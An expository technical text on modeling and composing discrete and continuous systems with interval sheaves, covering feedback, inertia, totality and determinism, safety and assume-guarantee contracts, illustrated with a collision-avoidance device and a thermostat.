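Spivak gives steady states as an example of such a summary. Each machine has a matrix that records its constant behaviors for each combination of constant signals at its ports. In the simplest case, the entries count these behaviors. The warning device has exactly one constant behavior with the input "clear," in which it stays at "level," and exactly one with "threat," in which it stays at "climb," so its matrix is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. The pilot's matrix is the same, and multiplying the two gives the matrix of the composite. Under a permanent threat, the pair therefore settles into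 a climb, which can be found without listing the 32 joint paths. The summary omits everything that changes over time, including the two-tick delay.

### Translating before or after composing

Engineers could connect Moore machines, and connect differential equations, long before anyone translated them into sheaves. The translation would be of little use if the composition rule for machines gave different results from these existing methods.

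Moore machines are usually composed by substitution. Each state of the composite consists of one state from each inner machine, and the update function takes an outer input y and a state s to u(φ(y, r(s)), s). That is, it reads the outputs from the current state, sends them along the wires, and updates every component with what arrives. In the example of the device and the pilot, this gives a Moore machine with four states, each consisting of a piece of advice and a maneuver.

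Schultz and colleagues prove that translating this composite into a machine gives the same result as translating the parts first and then applying the composition rule. In the second procedure, a section consists of a list y of outer inputs, a list a of inner inputs and a list s of states, with

aᵢ = φ(yᵢ, r(sᵢ)) and sᵢ₊₁ = u(aᵢ, sᵢ).

The first equation completely determines *a*, so we can substitute it into the second and eliminate *a*. This gives the definition of a section of the composite Moore machine. In the example, that machine has eight lists of inputs and four starting states, so there are again 32 sections of length 2.

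The proof for differential equations has the same form, with ṡ = f(a, s) in place of the update rule. For example, a component that accumulates its input a and displays the total s satisfies ṡ = a. Connecting its output to its input adds the condition a = s, so the matching pairs are given by the functions s with ṡ = s. Substituting s for a before translating gives the same equation.

Euler's method approximates a differential equation by advancing the state in time steps of length ε, from s to s + ε·f(a, s). Schultz and colleagues also cite an earlier result of Spivak's, that converting each component to a discrete simulation and then connecting the simulations gives the same discrete system as connecting the equations and then converting the result. That system may still be inaccurate. For the accumulator above, starting at 1 with steps of 0.1 seconds, it gives 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59, after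 one second. The exact value is e, about 2.72.

### Connecting discrete and continuous parts

A discrete machine and a continuous one cannot share a wire directly, because their signals belong to sheaves on different categories. Schultz and colleagues turn both into synchronous machines by applying the conversions described earlier to their input, output and state sheaves. In a composite behavior, both the signals and the phases recorded by Sync must then agree.

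Both conversions give the same result whether they are applied before or after wiring. An engineer can therefore connect all the discrete components while they are still graphs, which are easy to handle, and convert only the result. Likewise, the engineer can connect the continuous components as differential equations and convert them at the last step.

The types at the two ends of a wire still have to match, so advice such as "climb" must pass through a converter to reach an input that takes elevator angles. The converter can be a memoryless machine. Partway through a tick, the germ of the advice signal is the edge from the current piece of advice to the next. If the converter maps this edge to the angle for the current advice, its output is a step function that holds each angle until the next tick.

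In the model of Speranzon and colleagues, the pilot has this role and is a machine that turns the three pieces of advice into the elevator positions −δ, 0 and +δ. It stores nothing, so connecting it to the collision avoidance device leaves the device's internal behaviors unchanged. Their model gives the device a timer instead of using Sync, but the composition rule is the same. The next pullback connects this pair to the aircraft. A section of this pullback is a run of the device together with a flight path that satisfies the aircraft's equation for the resulting elevator positions.

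That pullback matches signals only at the elevator. Closing the loop would also require feeding the aircraft's altitude back to the device through another converter, which would sample the altitude once per period and convert it to the corresponding device input.

Control engineers can model such a combination as a hybrid automaton, which has both discrete and continuous states. Speranzon and colleagues object that the designer must then decide at the outset what the states of the whole system are, when it may jump, and which values a jump resets. In their approach, the designer makes these decisions for one component at a time, and the composition rule supplies the states of the whole. They concede that these decisions are easy in their small example. The example therefore shows that the method can connect the two kinds of model, but not that it saves work on a system of realistic size.

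## Checking that a system with feedback still runs

The composition rule gives a sheaf of behaviors for every wiring diagram, but it does not show whether the composite can keep running or whether its state and input determine what happens next. To find out, we start from a state and an input signal and ask how the machine can continue.

### At least one continuation, at most one continuation

Take a machine with internal behaviors S and inputs A. Let s₀ be a germ of S, and let a be an input signal of length ℓ that starts with the input germ in(s₀). A continuation of s₀ along a is a section s of S, also of length ℓ, with

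s|[0, 0] = s₀ and in(s) = a.

Schultz and colleagues call the morphism "in" total if every such pair (s₀, a) has at least one continuation, and deterministic if every pair has at most one. Equivalently, the morphism is total if the function sending each behavior s to the pair (s|[0, 0], in(s)) is surjective at every length, and deterministic if that function is injective at every length. Such conditions are called lifting conditions because they concern lifting a signal from A to S with a prescribed starting point.

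A controller is deterministic but not total if its table has no entry for some combination of state and input. A pilot who may take one or two ticks to carry out advice is total but not deterministic.

In discrete time, one can check both conditions on the graphs. For each state vertex and each input edge leaving the matching input vertex, one counts the state edges that leave the state vertex and map to that input edge. For a Moore machine the count is always one, because the update function gives exactly one next state.

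Schultz and colleagues give two differential equations without inputs that each fail one of these tests. A component without input ports still has an input sheaf, with exactly one section of each length, so its input can always be extended. The equation ẏ = y² with y(0) = 1 is not total, because its solution, 1/(1 − t), exists only for t < 1. The equation ẏ = 2√|y| with y(0) = 0 is not deterministic, because y can stay at 0 until any time c and then follow (t − c)². The second derivative of this solution jumps from 0 to 2 at time c, so the solution counts as a section only if the modeler has chosen a behavior type that allows such jumps.

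### Why short continuations are enough

To show that every state has a continuation along matching inputs of any length, it is enough to check short inputs. Schultz and colleagues prove that it suffices to find one positive δ such that every state has a continuation along every matching input of length at most δ. Suppose δ is 0.25 seconds and the input lasts 1.1 seconds. We continue the state for 0.25 seconds, take the germ at the end as the new starting state, and repeat three more times. A last piece of 0.1 seconds completes the input, and the sheaf condition glues the five pieces into one behavior.

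The same division works for determinism. If each piece has at most one continuation, two continuations of the whole input must agree on the first piece. They then start the second piece from the same germ, so they agree there too, and so on to the end.

The same δ has to work for every state. The solution of ẏ = y² that starts at a positive value y₀ becomes infinite at time 1/y₀. Every state can therefore continue for a short time, but a state of 1,000 can continue for less than a millisecond, and larger states for even less, so no δ works for every state. A solution that advances by ever shorter steps never gets past the time at which it becomes infinite. The bouncing ball mentioned earlier fails for the same reason, since the time left before it comes to rest can be arbitrarily short.

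Bock (2026), in *On local solutions to time-varying linear systems*, compares totality with the continuation property, which requires every solution on a closed interval to extend at least slightly beyond both ends. Totality concerns only the future, but it requires continuations of any length. The continuation property therefore allows solutions that become infinite after a finite time. This makes it suitable for studying an equation's solutions, but too weak to show that a component will run for an hour.

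### Two loops that fail

Schultz and colleagues show with two examples that feedback can destroy totality and determinism under the obvious definition, in which a machine is total or deterministic whenever its input morphism is.

Both examples use an identity machine, whose output always equals its current input. Its inputs, outputs and internal behaviors are all the same sheaf C. The input morphism is total and deterministic, because the only continuation along an input signal is that signal itself. When the output is connected to the input and no outer ports remain, the composition rule keeps the behaviors whose input equals their output, which is all of them. The loop's internal behaviors therefore still form C, but no outside signal determines which one occurs.

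In the first example, C consists of all functions of time whose values are each 1 or 2. Before the loop was closed, the incoming signal determined when the value changed. After it is closed, a system that starts at 1 may stay there, switch after a second, or switch a thousand times. It can always continue, but it is no longer deterministic.

In the second example, C describes a timer that runs from 0 to 1. A section of length ℓ is a starting reading p with p + ℓ ≤ 1, so no section is longer than one unit. The identity machine on C is total only because its inputs are also sections of C, so an input can be extended only as far as the timer can run. After we close the loop, the input sheaf has sections of every length, and totality requires the timer to run for any length of time. From a reading of 0.3, it can run for only 0.7 units, so the loop is no longer total, though it remains deterministic.

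### Inertia

Schultz and colleagues exclude these failures by adding a condition on the output. A machine is ε-inertial, for some positive ε, if there is a morphism that assigns to each internal behavior of length ℓ an output signal of length ℓ + ε whose first ℓ units are the actual output. A germ has length zero, so the morphism assigns it an output signal of length ε. The present state therefore fixes the output for the next ε units of time, whatever input arrives. We can call this signal the state's forecast.

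The forecast is always correct. Suppose a state s₀ continues as a behavior s of length ε. The morphism assigns s a signal of length 2ε, and the first half of this signal is the actual output out(s). It is also the forecast of s₀, because morphisms are compatible with restriction, so the forecast equals the actual output.

Neither identity machine is inertial. In the first example, the value 1 has different possible continuations, so no single forecast agrees with all of them. In the second, a timer at reading 1 has no forecast, because C has no section of positive length that starts there.

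A Moore machine is inertial by one tick, because its current input and state determine its next state and therefore its next output. The delay box described earlier is inertial by the length of its delay, because its germs contain the signal it is about to release.

A machine is total if its input morphism is total and its output morphism is inertial. Similarly, a machine is deterministic if its input morphism is deterministic and its output morphism is inertial.

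Many differential equations with inputs fail this stricter definition, even when they have exactly one solution for every input. One example is the accumulator ṡ = a, with input a and output s. Two smooth inputs can agree up to the present, along with all their derivatives, and differ from then on. Their outputs then differ too, so the present state does not determine the output for any positive length of time.

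### Why inertia survives wiring

Schultz and colleagues prove that any wiring of total machines is a total machine, and likewise for deterministic machines. The composite is inertial because its outputs are copies of its components' outputs, whose forecasts are already available. If the components have different values of ε, the smallest works for all of them.

To check totality, we start with a state s₀ of all the components together, with matching signals on every wire, and an outer input y of length ε. We construct a continuation in the following steps.

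1. The state s₀ has a forecast b, which gives every component's output for the next ε units.
2. The wiring diagram turns y and b into the signals φ(y, b) that arrive at the components' inputs.
3. The components are total, so there is a joint behavior s that starts at s₀ and has in(s) = φ(y, b).
4. The forecast is correct, so out(s) = b. Therefore in(s) = φ(y, out(s)), which is the condition for (s, y) to be a behavior of the composite.

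If one component has ε = 0.2 seconds and another has ε = 0.5 seconds, each round extends the behavior by 0.2 seconds, and five rounds extend it by a second. By the result about short continuations, the behavior can be extended to any length.

Determinism follows from the same steps. Every continuation of s₀ has the output b and therefore the inputs φ(y, b). If the components have at most one behavior with those inputs, so does the composite.

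Schultz and colleagues write the proof with pullbacks instead of individual signals. For the composite, the function that sends each behavior to its starting state and input is a pullback of the corresponding function for the components. Pullbacks preserve surjectivity and injectivity, and hence totality and determinism.

The theorem is also a reason for the ban on wires that run straight from an outer input to an outer output. Such a wire would act as an identity machine, which is not inertial in general. Schultz and colleagues point out that the theorem would not hold in traced monoidal categories, the usual algebraic setting for feedback, because these depend on identities.

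### A sufficient condition

Schultz and colleagues stress that their condition is sufficient but not necessary. Each of their two loops keeps one of the two properties although its component is not inertial. The accumulator keeps both. When its output feeds its input, it follows ṡ = s, which has exactly one solution from each starting value, and this solution continues for all future time. The present value also determines the whole future output, so the composite is total and deterministic even though its only component is neither.

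If the same loop contains a component that squares its input, we get ṡ = s² instead. The accumulator and the squaring component each have exactly one response to every input, but the loop's output becomes infinite in finite time from any positive starting value. For loops built from differential equations, an engineer should therefore derive the equation of the whole loop and apply the standard existence and uniqueness theorems to it.

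The proof also works when only some components are inertial, as long as every loop contains at least one of them and the other components have total input morphisms. The forecasts give the outputs of the inertial components for the next ε units. The other components form no loop among themselves, so we can continue them one after another, each with inputs we already know. Finally, we continue the inertial components. The composite then runs, but it may not be inertial, so an engineer who later puts it into a larger loop has to check that loop as well.

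### Checking a design

The first task is to find every loop in the wiring diagram. In the collision avoidance system, one loop runs from the device through the pilot and the aircraft back to the device.

The next task is to find a component in each loop whose state fixes its output for some minimum time. A device that reads the altitude once a second and changes its advice at the same instant does not qualify, because its state fixes the advice only until the next reading, which can be arbitrarily soon. If the device takes 0.1 seconds to compute new advice, its state always fixes the advice for at least 0.1 seconds. With that delay in the loop, the pilot can react instantly. The aircraft's equation must also have a solution for every control signal that the pilot can produce.

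When every component in a loop responds instantly, the components' rules combine into an equation that the signal must satisfy at each moment. The table shows four such loops, each with one memoryless component and continuous real-valued signals. The last column shows what happens when we add a one-millisecond delay.

| Output for input a | Behaviors without a delay | Behaviors with a 1 ms delay |
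|---|---|---|
| a | every signal | signals that repeat every millisecond |
| a + 1 | none | the value rises by 1 every millisecond |
| a/2 + 1 | the constant 2 | the distance from 2 halves every millisecond |
| a² | the constants 0 and 1 | the value is squared every millisecond |

Without a delay, only the first loop is not deterministic. The fourth loop is deterministic because a continuous signal cannot jump from 0 to 1. If the behavior type allowed jumps, the signal could switch between the two values at any time.

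With the delay, all four loops are total and deterministic. A modeler can always make a system pass the test by adding a tiny delay, but the resulting behavior may depend on the delay's length. In the second loop, a delay of one millisecond makes the value rise by 1,000 per second, and a delay of one microsecond makes it rise by a million per second. The modeler should therefore use a delay that the real device has.

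The second loop without a delay has no behaviors and so no starting states, but it still counts as total and deterministic because there are no cases to check. Inertia does not rule out this problem. Suppose the ports carry constant signals, each either 0 or 1, and a component accepts only the input 0 and always outputs 1. It has a single state, and it can always continue because its input stays at 0. It meets every condition above, but connecting its output to its input leaves no behavior. The engineer must therefore also find at least one starting state in which the signals on all wires match. Contracts require this check too, because a machine with no behaviors satisfies every contract. Moore machines always have such a state, provided that each has at least one state and every outer input has at least one possible value. We can choose the states freely, read off the outputs and send them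 along the wires.

An engineer can do these checks on the graphs of discrete components before combining those components with continuous ones. Schultz and colleagues prove that the conversion to synchronous machines preserves inertia, totality and determinism.

### When the composite equation has extra solutions

Engineers often eliminate the signals on the internal wires and keep a single equation for the whole system. Kirchhoff (2026), in *Interconnection of port-Hamiltonian systems is not dynamical*, shows that this equation can have solutions that the connected components cannot produce.

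Port-Hamiltonian systems model circuits, robot arms, gas networks and other systems that exchange energy. Each port carries a pair of variables, such as a voltage and a current, whose product is power. A Dirac structure describes how power passes, without loss, between the system's energy storage, its resistive parts and its ports. Connecting Dirac structures gives another Dirac structure at each point of the state space. Engineers usually conclude that the connected system is also port-Hamiltonian and leave out the internal port variables.

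Kirchhoff instead uses interval sheaves to compare whole trajectories. A trajectory of the connected components must have port signals that satisfy every component's equations and are continuous, or at least integrable. Every such trajectory solves the composite equation, but the composite equation can also have solutions that don't correspond to any such trajectory.

In Kirchhoff's counterexample, the composite equation allows the state x to follow any differentiable curve. In the connected components, x must also satisfy ẋ = −λ(x)y wherever λ(x) is not zero. Here y is an internal port signal, and λ is a smooth function that is zero at a point x₀. Suppose λ(x) = (x − x₀)² and x passes through x₀ at speed 1. At a time t before or after the crossing, y must equal −1/t², which is −100 at 0.1 seconds and −10,000 at 0.01 seconds. No continuous or integrable signal has these values all the way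 to the crossing. No such signal can even bring x to x₀ from another point in a finite time, because the integral of 1/(x − x₀)² up to x₀ is infinite.

The composite equation still defines a dynamical system, although the paper's title might suggest otherwise. That system has more trajectories than the connected components have. A proof that every solution of the composite equation avoids some danger therefore also holds for the components, but a proof that the system can reach a certain state, or can continue from one, may not. In the counterexample, x can cross x₀ under the composite equation, but never in the connected components.

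Kirchhoff proves that the extra solutions in the counterexample cannot occur if the Dirac structures do not vary with the state or, more generally, if a certain intersection of them has the same dimension at every state. All the practical examples known to Kirchhoff meet this condition. The extra solutions also cannot occur in port-Hamiltonian differential equations without feed-through, meaning that no output depends directly on the current input. Their outputs are continuous functions of the state, so a continuous trajectory always has continuous port signals. The differential equations that Schultz and colleagues turn into machines have no feed-through either, so connecting them before or after the translation gives the same behaviors.

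## Writing safety contracts and combining them

A machine can be total and deterministic and still be unsafe. For example, a thermostat that never calls for heat is total and deterministic because it always has exactly one way to continue. To rule it out, an engineer has to specify which combinations of input and output signals are acceptable. Schultz and colleagues do this with safety contracts.

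### What a safety contract allows

A box has input signals in a sheaf A and output signals in a sheaf B. A safety contract C on this box gives, for each length ℓ, a set C(ℓ) of allowed pairs (a, b), where a is an input signal and b an output signal, both of length ℓ. The only condition is that if C allows a pair, it also allows every restriction of that pair. This makes C a sub-presheaf of A × B.

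A machine validates C if the pair (in(s), out(s)) belongs to C for every internal behavior s.

Schultz and colleagues give the example of a discrete machine that must output False within five seconds whenever it receives True twice in a row. With one tick per second, if the inputs at ticks 0 and 1 are both True, at least one of the outputs at ticks 2 to 6 must be False. Checking this requires a section of length 6. A longer section satisfies the contract if every part of length 6 does. Every section shorter than 6 also satisfies it, because it is too short to contain a violation.

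Suppose the inputs at ticks 0 and 1 are True and the machine outputs True at every tick from 0 to 8. Cutting this section at tick 4 gives two sections of length 4, and the contract allows both. They have the same germ at tick 4, so they glue back into the original section of length 8, which the contract forbids. The allowed sections therefore form a presheaf but not a sheaf.

If contracts had to be sheaves, this one would exclude nothing, because it allows all sections of length 1, every discrete section of positive length is a gluing of those, and a sheaf contains all such gluings. The internal behaviors of a machine do form a sheaf, because a machine can store the past in its germs, for instance by counting down the seconds that remain. A contract cannot use this memory, because the signals at the ports at tick 4 do not record what arrived at ticks 0 and 1.

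*Compositional contracts for hybrid dynamical systems* (Spivak, 2017) describes contracts as subsheaves, but on open intervals, each covered by all the strictly smaller intervals inside it. Such a contract does not have to allow every gluing of two compliant pieces, so the five-second rule is still a valid contract.

### The composite contract

When several components with contracts are wired together, two steps give a contract for the outer box.

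1. Join the contracts: consider every way of assigning signals to all the wires such that each component's contract allows the signals at its ports.
2. Hide the inner wires: from each of these assignments, keep only the signals at the outer ports.

In symbols, let C be the contracts of all the components taken together, y an outer input signal and b a list of signals for the inner output ports. As in the composition rule for machines, φ(y, b) gives the signals that arrive at the inner input ports. If ψ(b) denotes the signals that reach the outer output ports, the composite contract D is

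D(ℓ) = {(y, ψ(b)) : (φ(y, b), b) ∈ C(ℓ)}.

An outer pair is therefore acceptable if some choice of inner signals, together with that pair, forms an acceptable assignment. Restricting all the signals in an acceptable assignment gives another acceptable assignment, so D is again a safety contract.

For example, suppose a sensor's reading is always within 1 degree of the true temperature, and a display always shows a value within 2 degrees of the reading. After we hide the reading, the composite contract requires the displayed value to be within 3 degrees of the true temperature. It requires nothing more, because for any such value we can choose a reading one third of the way from the true temperature to the displayed value.

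Schultz and Spivak write the composite contract as a logical formula and show that it is the strongest contract that follows from the components' contracts. Any other contract that follows from these allows everything the composite contract allows, and possibly more. In one of Spivak's examples, four suppliers who know nothing about one another deliver components that share seven wires. Only three of the wires reach the outside, so the composite contract constrains three signals and hides four.

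Schultz and colleagues define a contracted machine as a machine together with a contract that it validates. They prove that when contracted machines are wired together, the composite machine validates the composite contract, so it is also a contracted machine. The proof starts from a behavior of the composite, which is a pair (s, y) with in(s) = φ(y, out(s)). The components validate their contracts, so (in(s), out(s)) belongs to C. Setting b = out(s) then satisfies the definition of D.

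The theorem holds for every wiring diagram, including those with feedback, and does not require inertia. If a supplier delivers a component with a stricter contract, the composite contract stays the same or becomes stricter, so earlier conclusions about the system remain valid.

Engineers usually want to know whether a system meets a target, such as a minimum temperature. To prove that it does, they have to show that the composite contract allows nothing that the target forbids. The theorem does not help with that step, and the thermostat example shows what such a proof involves.

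### A thermostat, a furnace and a room

Schultz and Spivak describe the contracts of the thermostat, the furnace and the room without numbers. Suppose T is the room temperature in degrees Celsius, q is the rate at which the furnace heats the room, in degrees per minute, and the suppliers guarantee the following.

- **Room:** apart from the furnace's heat, the temperature falls by at most 0.5 °C per minute.
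- **Thermostat:** if T has been below 19 °C for a full minute, the thermostat is calling for heat. It must therefore start the call within a minute of the drop and continue until the room is back at 19 °C.
- **Furnace:** q is never negative, and it is at least 2 °C per minute during a call.

During a call, the temperature therefore rises by at least 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 °C per minute. The room's output goes to the thermostat, the thermostat's to the furnace, and the furnace's to the room. The temperature also goes to an outer port.

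We want to prove that a room that starts at 19 °C or above never falls below 18.5 °C. As a condition on whole sections, however, this is not a safety contract. A section that starts at 15 °C, climbs to 20 °C and then drops to 18 °C would comply, but the part of it that starts at 20 °C would not. The target therefore has to apply to every pair of times in a section:

if T(t₁) ≥ 19 and t₁ ≤ t₂, then T(t₂) ≥ 18.5.

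If T(t₂) is 19 or more, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise the argument is as follows.

1. The temperature changes continuously, so there is a last moment s between t₁ and t₂ at which it equals 19 °C. It stays below 19 °C from then until t₂.
2. If t₂ is at most one minute after s, the furnace may not have supplied any heat yet. The room has lost at most 0.5 °C, so T(t₂) ≥ 18.5.
3. If t₂ is later than that, the temperature was still at least 18.5 °C one minute after s. The thermostat has been calling for heat since then, and the temperature has been rising by at least 1.5 °C per minute. Again T(t₂) ≥ 18.5.

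By the same reasoning, the room takes at most 20 seconds to warm from 18.5 °C to 19 °C, so the temperature is never below 19 °C for more than 80 seconds at a time.

The proof doesn't rely on how the devices work, but it depends heavily on the numbers in the contracts. The table shows the lowest temperature that the contracts still guarantee when one of them changes.

| Change | Guaranteed minimum |
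|---|---|
| None | 18.5 °C |
| The room may lose 1 °C per minute | 18 °C |
| The furnace may need 2 minutes to warm up | 17.5 °C |
| The furnace supplies only 0.4 °C per minute | none |
| The thermostat has no deadline for its call | none |

With the weak furnace, the room can keep losing 0.1 °C per minute during a call. None of these contracts sets an upper limit on the room's temperature either, since a thermostat that always calls for heat meets its contract. To keep the room from overheating, the engineer would need a rule for ending the call and a maximum heating rate.

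### Contracts that are too easy to meet

The last row of the table shows the difficulty with liveness described earlier. If the thermostat's supplier guarantees only that a call will come eventually, the corresponding safety contract allows every section, including those in which the room cools for hours.

A machine can also meet a demanding contract by having too few behaviors. A machine validates a contract if all of its behaviors comply, so a machine with no behaviors validates every contract. One such machine is the earlier loop without a delay, whose only component always outputs 1 more than its input. It validates both the contract "the aircraft never collide" and the contract "the aircraft are always colliding."

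A model that runs only briefly causes a less obvious version of the same problem. A thermostat model with no sections longer than 50 seconds validates the thermostat's contract even if it never calls for heat, because none of its sections lasts a full minute.

The checks from the previous section exclude both cases. Schultz and colleagues point out that one can also require contracted machines to be total. The composite is then total and validates the composite contract, so if it has a starting state, it has behaviors of every length.

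One can also check a contract before anyone builds the component. *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming* (2021) calls a contract consistent if every input it covers has at least one acceptable output. Checking consistency catches contracts that nothing can satisfy, but it doesn't replace the checks on machines. The contract "output equals input plus 1" is consistent, but the loop built from it is still empty. A contract that requires the current output to equal the input one second from now is also consistent, but a device could only meet it by predicting its input.

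### When each guarantee depends on the other

Many suppliers guarantee a device's behavior only under a condition. Suppose device P receives a signal x and sends a signal y, and device Q receives y and sends x. P's supplier guarantees that y is at most 1 whenever x is at most 1. Q's supplier guarantees that x is at most 1 whenever y is at most 1. Each guarantee provides the condition the other needs, but together they don't imply that both signals stay at or below 1, because both guarantees also hold if x and y are always above 1.

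This conclusion does not follow. If x and y both equal 2 at all times, neither condition applies, so both contracts hold. The composite contract therefore allows x = y = 2, and the loop can actually behave this way if P and Q copy their inputs.

Circular arguments, in which each process's guarantee relies on the other's, are sometimes valid. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives an example with two processes that share the variables c and d, both initially 0. One process repeatedly sets c to the value of d, and the other repeatedly sets d to the value of c. Each process keeps its own variable at 0 as long as the other variable stays at 0, and both variables do stay at 0 forever. The same argument fails if the specifications say "eventually equals 1" instead of "always equals 0." Each process still meets its specification, because it will copy a 1 if the other variable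 becomes 1, but both variables stay at 0.

Abadi and Lamport explain the difference by when a violation happens. If a variable must always be 0, the violation happens at the step that changes it. Each process's specification forbids it from breaking its guarantee while the other process is still keeping its own, so neither can change its variable first. Never reaching 1 is a "sin of omission" that doesn't happen at any particular step, so neither process is the first to fail.

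Abadi and Plotkin, in *A Logical View of Composition*, prove a general version for safety properties by induction on the length of a behavior. In their model, every step belongs to one process, and a process's guarantee restricts only its own steps. If all guarantees have held so far, the next step can break only the guarantee of the process that takes it. That process's assumption still holds, so its step must satisfy the guarantee.

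Components in an interval sheaf do not take turns. The signals x and y can both exceed 1 from the same instant on, with neither failing first. We can restore the argument with a delay in one of the devices and a condition on the start. Suppose P takes 0.1 seconds to respond, and its supplier guarantees:

if x(t) ≤ 1, then y(t + 0.1) ≤ 1.

Q's contract stays the same. Suppose also that y is at most 1 during the first 0.1 seconds. Then x is at most 1 during the same 0.1 seconds by Q's contract, so y is at most 1 for the next 0.1 seconds by P's contract, and so on. 36,000 rounds of this argument cover an hour. Each round has to cover at least some fixed length of time, as in the proof that total machines compose.

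The argument needs both the delay and the starting condition. Without the starting condition, the constant signals x = y = 2 satisfy both contracts. Without the delay, x(t) = y(t) = 1 + t satisfies them, although both signals start at 1 and change continuously.

The starting condition cannot be a safety contract. A restriction may begin at any moment, so a contract that limits y during the first 0.1 seconds of every section limits it at all times. The result for the loop is therefore that once y has been at most 1 for 0.1 seconds, it stays at most 1, which has the same form as the target for the room.

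Control theorists meet the same problem with differential equations. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns about circular implications and cites a counterexample in which the equations are not locally Lipschitz, meaning roughly that a tiny change in a signal can cause a disproportionately large change in a rate. The equations ẋ = 2√|y| and ẏ = 2√|x|, starting from x = y = 0, are of this kind. As long as either variable stays at 0, so does the other. But both can also leave 0 together, because x = y = t² is a solution.

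*Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) distinguishes two ways of satisfying a contract. Under weak satisfaction, a component keeps its guarantee for as long as its assumption holds. This is enough for components in series, but a counterexample shows that it is not enough for feedback, which requires a stronger notion. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) uses a proof by induction much like the one for P and Q. In the paper's proof, the guarantees on one time interval of length δ imply the guarantees on the next.

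Sometimes an engineer can avoid the circular argument. If P's supplier can guarantee y ≤ 1 whatever x does, Q's guarantee follows. The method in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) relies on finding such a statement, a "bridge formula" that one component guarantees and the other assumes. According to *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000), several sound circular proof rules fail to prove some true properties of composite systems. The paper gives a circular rule without this gap, and shows how to convert efficiently between proofs that use its circular rules and noncircular proofs. Circular proofs under those rules may therefore be more convenient, but they cannot prove more than noncircular proofs can.

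### Assume-guarantee contracts

Most work on contracts states the assumption and the guarantee separately. *Contracts for System Design*, by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, aims to give a unified account of this field. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (E, M) of sets of behaviors, where E is the assumption about the component's environment and M is the guarantee. A component satisfies the contract if all its behaviors in E are also in M. We can replace M with M ∪ ¬E, where ¬E is the set of behaviors outside E, without changing which components satisfy the contract. A contract in this form is called saturated.

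*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the usual rule for combining saturated contracts:

M = M₁ ∩ M₂ and E = (E₁ ∩ E₂) ∪ ¬(M₁ ∩ M₂).

The guarantees combine as safety contracts do before we hide the inner wires, but the composite also has an assumption. For constant signals in the loop of P and Q without a delay, the composite guarantee allows x and y to be both at most 1 or both greater than 1, and the composite assumption excludes only the second case. Setting x = y = 2 meets the guarantee but breaks the assumption, so the engineer can see that the assumption still has to be proved. A safety contract has no separate place to record such an assumption. Since the loop has no outside environment that could make the assumption true, proving it still takes something like the delay and the starting condition.

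Another operation, the quotient, gives the requirement on a missing part. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) defines the quotient of a system contract by a component contract as the largest contract whose composition with the component contract refines the system contract. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Suppose a displayed temperature must be within 3 degrees of the true one, and we already have the sensor accurate to 1 degree. The quotient requires the display to be within 3 degrees of the true temperature whenever the sensor is within 1 degree of it. A display that receives only the sensor's reading can ensure this by staying within 2 degrees of it.

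Assume-guarantee contracts also have better software. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses Pacti, an open-source Python package that computes the contract of a composite system in terms of its interface variables alone. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) addresses the same task for GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic that can also express some liveness properties. In both cases the main work is eliminating the inner variables, which corresponds to hiding the inner wires. Speranzon and colleagues object that suppliers may write their contracts in different formalisms, which makes the contract of the whole hard to describe. Interval sheaves are meant to provide a common language for these formalisms.

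One cannot directly translate a saturated contract into a safety contract, because M ∪ ¬E is usually not closed under restriction. Suppose x stays at 1 for ten seconds and then rises to 2, while y is already 2 from second 5 on. Over 20 seconds, P's assumption fails, so the behavior belongs to M ∪ ¬E. Its restriction to the first eight seconds does not, because there the assumption holds and the guarantee fails. The specification "E implies M" allows such behaviors, although no correct implementation could produce them. In their earlier paper *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport therefore used what they called the realizable part of "E implies M," which excludes them. They later decided it was better to require M to be true "at least one step longer than E is".

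Abadi and Plotkin use the set E → M, which contains the behaviors that satisfy M at least as long as they satisfy E. It is the largest safety property contained in M ∪ ¬E. In their model, behaviors have a fixed beginning, and a safety property only has to be closed under taking initial parts. Once the environment breaks the assumption E, the component has no further obligations.

Schultz and colleagues note that safety contracts on Int form a Heyting algebra, a structure with its own "and," "or" and "if … then," so these contracts also have an operation E → M. But they are closed under taking any part, so a section satisfies E → M only if every part that satisfies E also satisfies M. If x exceeds 1 for a second and then returns to 1, y must be at most 1 again as soon as x is. A component that needs time to recover would violate this contract.

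A supplier may instead want a guarantee that lapses for good after misuse, like a warranty. A safety contract on x and y alone cannot express this. It would have to allow a long section in which x exceeds 1 at the start and y stays at 2 afterwards. It would then have to allow the later part of that section, where x is at most 1 and y is 2 throughout, so the guarantee would exclude nothing. The supplier can add an output port that shows whether misuse has occurred. The contract can then require y to be at most 1 whenever x is at most 1 and the port shows no misuse. It can also require x to exceed 1 at some point between any moment when the port shows no misuse and any later moment when it shows misuse. Both requirements still hold after restriction. But they allow sections in which the port shows misuse from the start, so the engineer has to check separately that it shows no misuse when the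 device is first switched on.

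## Temporal type theory: a logic for statements about behavior

So far we have written contracts in ordinary words and some formulas. To check a proof about a large system line by line, an engineer needs a language with a fixed grammar and fixed rules of inference. Every topos has such a language, but the language of the topos of sheaves on Int does not suit contracts, because a safety contract is usually a presheaf but not a sheaf. Schultz and Spivak therefore changed the time-line before building their logic.

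### Why the real line does not work

The obvious time-line is the real line, where a behavior type assigns a set of behaviors to every open interval (a, b). In the logic of any topological space, a statement that is true on several open sets is also true on their union. For some requirements this is wrong. Schultz and Spivak give the example of a "roughly monotonic" signal f, which satisfies

f(t₁) ≤ f(t₂) whenever t₁ + 5 ≤ t₂.

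An interval of length 4 does not contain two times that are 5 seconds apart, so every signal, even one that falls steadily, satisfies the rule over (0, 4) and over (2, 6). On the real line these two intervals cover (0, 6), so every signal would also satisfy the rule over (0, 6). Repeating the argument extends this to intervals of any length, so the rule would exclude no signals.

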